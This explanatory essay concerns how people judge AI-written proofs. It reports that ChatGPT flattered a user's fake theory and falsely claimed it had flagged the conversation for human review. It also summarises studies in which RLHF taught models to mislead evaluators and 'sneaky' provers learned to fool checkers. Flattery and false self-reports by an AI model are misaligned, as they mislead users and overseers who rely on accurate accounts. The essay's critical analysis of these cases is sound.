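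Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was delusional and got reassuring answers. He also tried Google's Gemini, which replied that if the theory were viable, it would be the work of an almost unprecedented mind. Brooks found this comforting, but it could be true of any worthless theory, because it only describes what would follow if the theory worked.

On May 24 he opened a new conversation with Gemini and asked, in neutral and hypothetical terms, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. This time the reply put the chance that it was real close to zero. For half an hour he copied each model's replies to the other, until ChatGPT's replies conceded that the discovery was fake.

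Gemini's second answer seems to have been based mostly on how rarely people without training break modern encryption. The claim could also be tested directly, because someone who can break encryption can prove it by recovering a message that somebody else has encrypted, and anyone can check the result. The only cryptography expert who answered Brooks sent him puzzles of roughly this kind, then stopped responding. A good reply from ChatGPT would have proposed such a test before suggesting that Brooks write to security agencies.

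Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole conversation, which was more than a million words long. He applied OpenAI's safety tools to a stretch of over 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages in that stretch and flattered him as unique in 91%.

Adler also found false claims about what ChatGPT had done. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that when Brooks realised he had been misled, ChatGPT's replies repeatedly stated that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no way of doing. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature.

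OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation took place with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Milton adds that GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the conversation, was designed to flatter users less. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025.

### An amateur with a correct proof

Price's problem was about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not. You can score such a set by adding up 1/(n × log n) for every number n in it, using natural logarithms. In 1966, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if a set contains only very large numbers, its score can't be much more than 1. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had proved the best known limit, about 1.399.

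The prompt, which appears in pr337h4m's Hacker News discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet and asked for "a full unconditional proof or disproof". The model worked for 80 minutes. Price told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that he didn't know the problem's history and that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution". He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts.

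The central idea is to divide a number by a randomly chosen prime or prime power that goes into it. For 12, the choices are 2, 3 and 4. The method chooses 2 and 4 with probability log 2 ÷ log 12 each, about 28%, and 3 with probability log 3 ÷ log 12, about 44%. These probabilities add up to 100% because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Repeating the step produces a chain such as 12, 4, 2, 1, in which every number divides the ones before it.

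A chain like this can contain at most one member of a primitive set, so the probabilities that a random chain contains each member add up to at most 1. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) construct random chains that contain each large number n with probability close to 1/(n × log n). Over the whole set, these probabilities add up to nearly the set's score, so the score can't be much above 1.

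Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao shortened it. Both are among the paper's eight authors, as are Price and Barreto. The group credits the first proof to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro, but wrote and reviewed the final proofs itself. Math Inc. also used its software to produce a Lean version. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* now lists the conjecture as proved, with the proof verified in Lean.

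### What separated the two cases

A reader judging by presentation would have wrongly trusted Brooks over Price. ChatGPT's messages to Brooks had headings, bullet points and mathematical symbols, while Price's correct proof was hard to follow. Jim Portegies, the Eindhoven mathematician, describes in Vels a "strong temptation to trust a well-formulated text".

The requests were a better guide. Price gave the model a precise statement written by other people and allowed for the possibility that it was false. Chronoarithmics was never a precise statement, so nobody could have proved or refuted it as a whole, though its claims about encryption and the knapsack problem could be tested.

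Advice to ask an expert is much easier to follow for a known problem than for a theory you have just invented. Brooks sent screenshots to four friends, who were as enthusiastic as he was, and then wrote to dozens of strangers, who mostly ignored him. Price had a collaborator who studied mathematics and a public website where specialists already discussed the problem.

Price's success is also weak evidence about whether the next amateur's proof is correct. One contributor to the discussion on Bloom's page points out that people run these models thousands of times on Erdős problems and report almost only the successes.

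### How people judge answers they can't check

Few experiments test how non-experts respond to model-written proofs, but several test closely related judgements. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated its accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

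The wording of a doubt also affects how people respond to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still relied on some of its wrong answers. An impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

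A model's training can also make its mistakes harder for people to see. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks.

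In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried to train for the opposite effect, using school arithmetic problems. They trained a small model to judge solutions and a larger model to write them. In a "helpful" role, the larger model learned to write correct solutions that the small one would accept. In a "sneaky" role, it learned to write wrong solutions that would fool the small one. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the sneaky ones. Training with a weaker checker can therefore make a model's correct solutions easier for people to check, but the same method can also train a model to deceive them.

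Research mathematics is much harder than school arithmetic, and a lay reader may be unable to follow even an honest, readable proof. Later work on proofs has concentrated on getting models to assess themselves accurately. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, was rewarded partly for reporting the flaws in its own proof.

Training for users' approval has caused trouble in commercial models as well. Milton recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT to put more weight on user satisfaction, then withdrew the change after people complained that it was flattering them. The company announced the withdrawal about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so that update alone probably doesn't explain what happened to him.

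### When a model claims success

A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. For proofs, the available tests mostly record whether the model presented its answer as complete, which is a cruder measure.

In First Proof's June round, 17 of the 39 answers passed. Four of the 22 that failed included an explicit statement that they were incomplete. If the other 35 were all presented as complete proofs, only 49% of the answers presented as complete passed. Apparently, none of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed answers included a statement that they were incomplete.

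Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro ten more times on Price's problem, asking it not to search the internet. After a quick reading, a contributor to Bloom's page reported that eight runs produced a claimed proof, while the other two produced only a judgment that the conjecture was plausible. One of those two stopped after about two minutes and may have malfunctioned. The two answers without a proof were also the longest.

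The model admitted failure in two of ten cases, but this was a problem it could solve, so the figures don't show how often it would admit failure on one it couldn't. The earlier tests with false statements suggest that this rate depends heavily on the model.

A stated percentage would be more useful than a bare "yes", but someone has to test such percentages on many proofs. Suppose a model gives each of ten proofs a 90% chance of being correct, when its true success rate is 70%. There is still about a 15% chance that nine or ten of the proofs are correct, which would make the 90% figure look accurate. A test on a hundred proofs would almost certainly reveal the overconfidence, but experts would have to check all hundred.

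### What developers ask of their models

In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty when it matters to the user. It ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the corresponding document for Claude, its constitution, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

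OpenAI's ranking alone doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a hedged right answer scores 3 points and no answer scores 2. If a hedged wrong answer scores 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a hedged wrong answer scores −2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Both scorings are consistent with OpenAI's ranking. The right one depends on how much a mistake would harm the user, which the model often doesn't know.

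These documents are aims, and a product can fall short of them. OpenAI first published its Model Spec a year before Brooks's conversation.

Mathematicians have begun to set norms for people who use models. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, as Boldt summarises it, asks authors to disclose any use of a language model and to supply formal proofs where feasible. Boldt would also require the exact prompt and software set-up. He argues that it is fair to ask more of these authors than of others because they have done much less work and because reviewers need protection from a flood of quickly produced papers.

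### Label, withhold or decline?

One policy is to answer every question but label each claim as proved, tested, recalled or guessed. This keeps potentially valuable answers, including Price's, and shows the user where to start checking, which a single warning at the end of a long answer doesn't.

But labels such as "recalled" or "worked out here" are generated text too. They can be wrong, and they can be hard to verify. ChatGPT's claim to have reported itself was in effect a false label. Even an honest model may be unable to trace where a step came from. Contributors to Bloom's page searched the published summary of GPT-5.4 Pro's reasoning for how it had found its random chain. They found no mention of the von Mangoldt function, the formula behind the chain's probabilities, and asking the model afterwards didn't settle the matter.

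Readers can also take a correct label to cover claims it doesn't. After experts had confirmed the primitive-set proof, someone had ChatGPT draw a poster about it. The experts' confirmation didn't extend to the poster, in which another contributor found four major errors, including a wrong description of how the chain moves.

Warnings stop being useful if a model puts them on every answer. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 1,000 carry a warning, an answer with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as if there were no warnings, and users will soon learn to skip them. If the model warns on only 150 answers, including 80 of the wrong ones, an answer with a warning has a 53% chance of being wrong, and an answer without one has about a 2% chance.

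A stricter policy is for the model to call its work a "proposed proof" or an "argument" until a proof assistant has accepted it. Tao told Live Science that making models write in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs. He also warned that models given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it. The software around the model should therefore add the word "proof", along with the proof assistant's output and the exact statement checked, so that the model can't claim a check that never happened.

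If models used the word "proof" only for formally verified arguments, many sound arguments would not be called proofs. Mathematicians accept informal proofs every day, but a user might take "proposed proof" to mean "probably wrong". Answers to most practical questions would never qualify, because nobody has formalised problems such as the user's pension or auction. A user who does see the word "proof" may also forget to ask whether the formal statement matches their question.

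The most cautious policy is for the model to decline whenever it can't verify its answer, so that the user has no false proof to act on. This suits cases where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, such as a safety calculation for a building. But a model that declined every open problem would not have given Price his proof, and users who get too many refusals may turn to a less careful model.

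The best choice depends on what the user will do with the answer. Price wanted something to show to a better mathematician, so a rough proposed proof was useful even with a substantial chance of error. Brooks was about to contact government agencies, so ChatGPT could have kept discussing his theory but declined to draft the letters until the theory had passed a test. As a default, I would combine the first two policies, with few labels and no unjustified use of "proof". I would have the model refuse only to help with actions that depend on an unchecked result.

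### One answer, rewritten

Suppose a woman is selling her house. She expects about ten offers, one at a time, and must accept or reject each before the next arrives. She asks a model what to do and gets this answer:

> Mathematicians have proved that the optimal strategy is to reject the first 37% of offers and then accept the first one that beats them all, so this strategy guarantees you the best price.

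The answer draws on a real theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the best price. It is about the strategy with the highest chance of getting the single best offer, under assumptions that the answer leaves out. A better answer would be:

> If you expect exactly ten offers and care only about getting the best one, I suggest turning down the first three, then taking the first offer that beats all of those. This gets you the best offer only about 40% of the time, so it may be a poor plan if you would be happy with a good price. The main risk is a 30% chance that the best offer is among the first three, in which case you would end up with the tenth offer, however low it is. I have assumed that the offers come in random order and that you can't go back to an earlier buyer, but I don't know whether either is true for you. I calculated the 40% from the fact that, under these assumptions, the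 best offer is equally likely to come in any of the ten places. If it comes in place k, after the first three, you get it only if the best of the k − 1 earlier offers was among the first three, and the chance of that is 3/(k − 1). Adding up the cases gives 0.3 × (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9), or 39.9%. I also simulated 100,000 sales, and the rule found the best offer in 39.8% of them. The program and its output are attached. I recall that no other rule has a better chance under these assumptions, which is a standard result about the "secretary problem", but I haven't proved it here. What is the lowest price you would be happy with? If you have one in mind, I should work out a different plan.

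The recommendation and its main limitation come first, so a reader who stops after one paragraph still has them. She can check the 39.9% on a calculator. She has reason to trust the line about the simulation only if the chat window shows that the program ran. If she replies that she would be happy with any offer above $400,000, her goal has changed, and the theorem about finding the single best offer no longer applies to her question.
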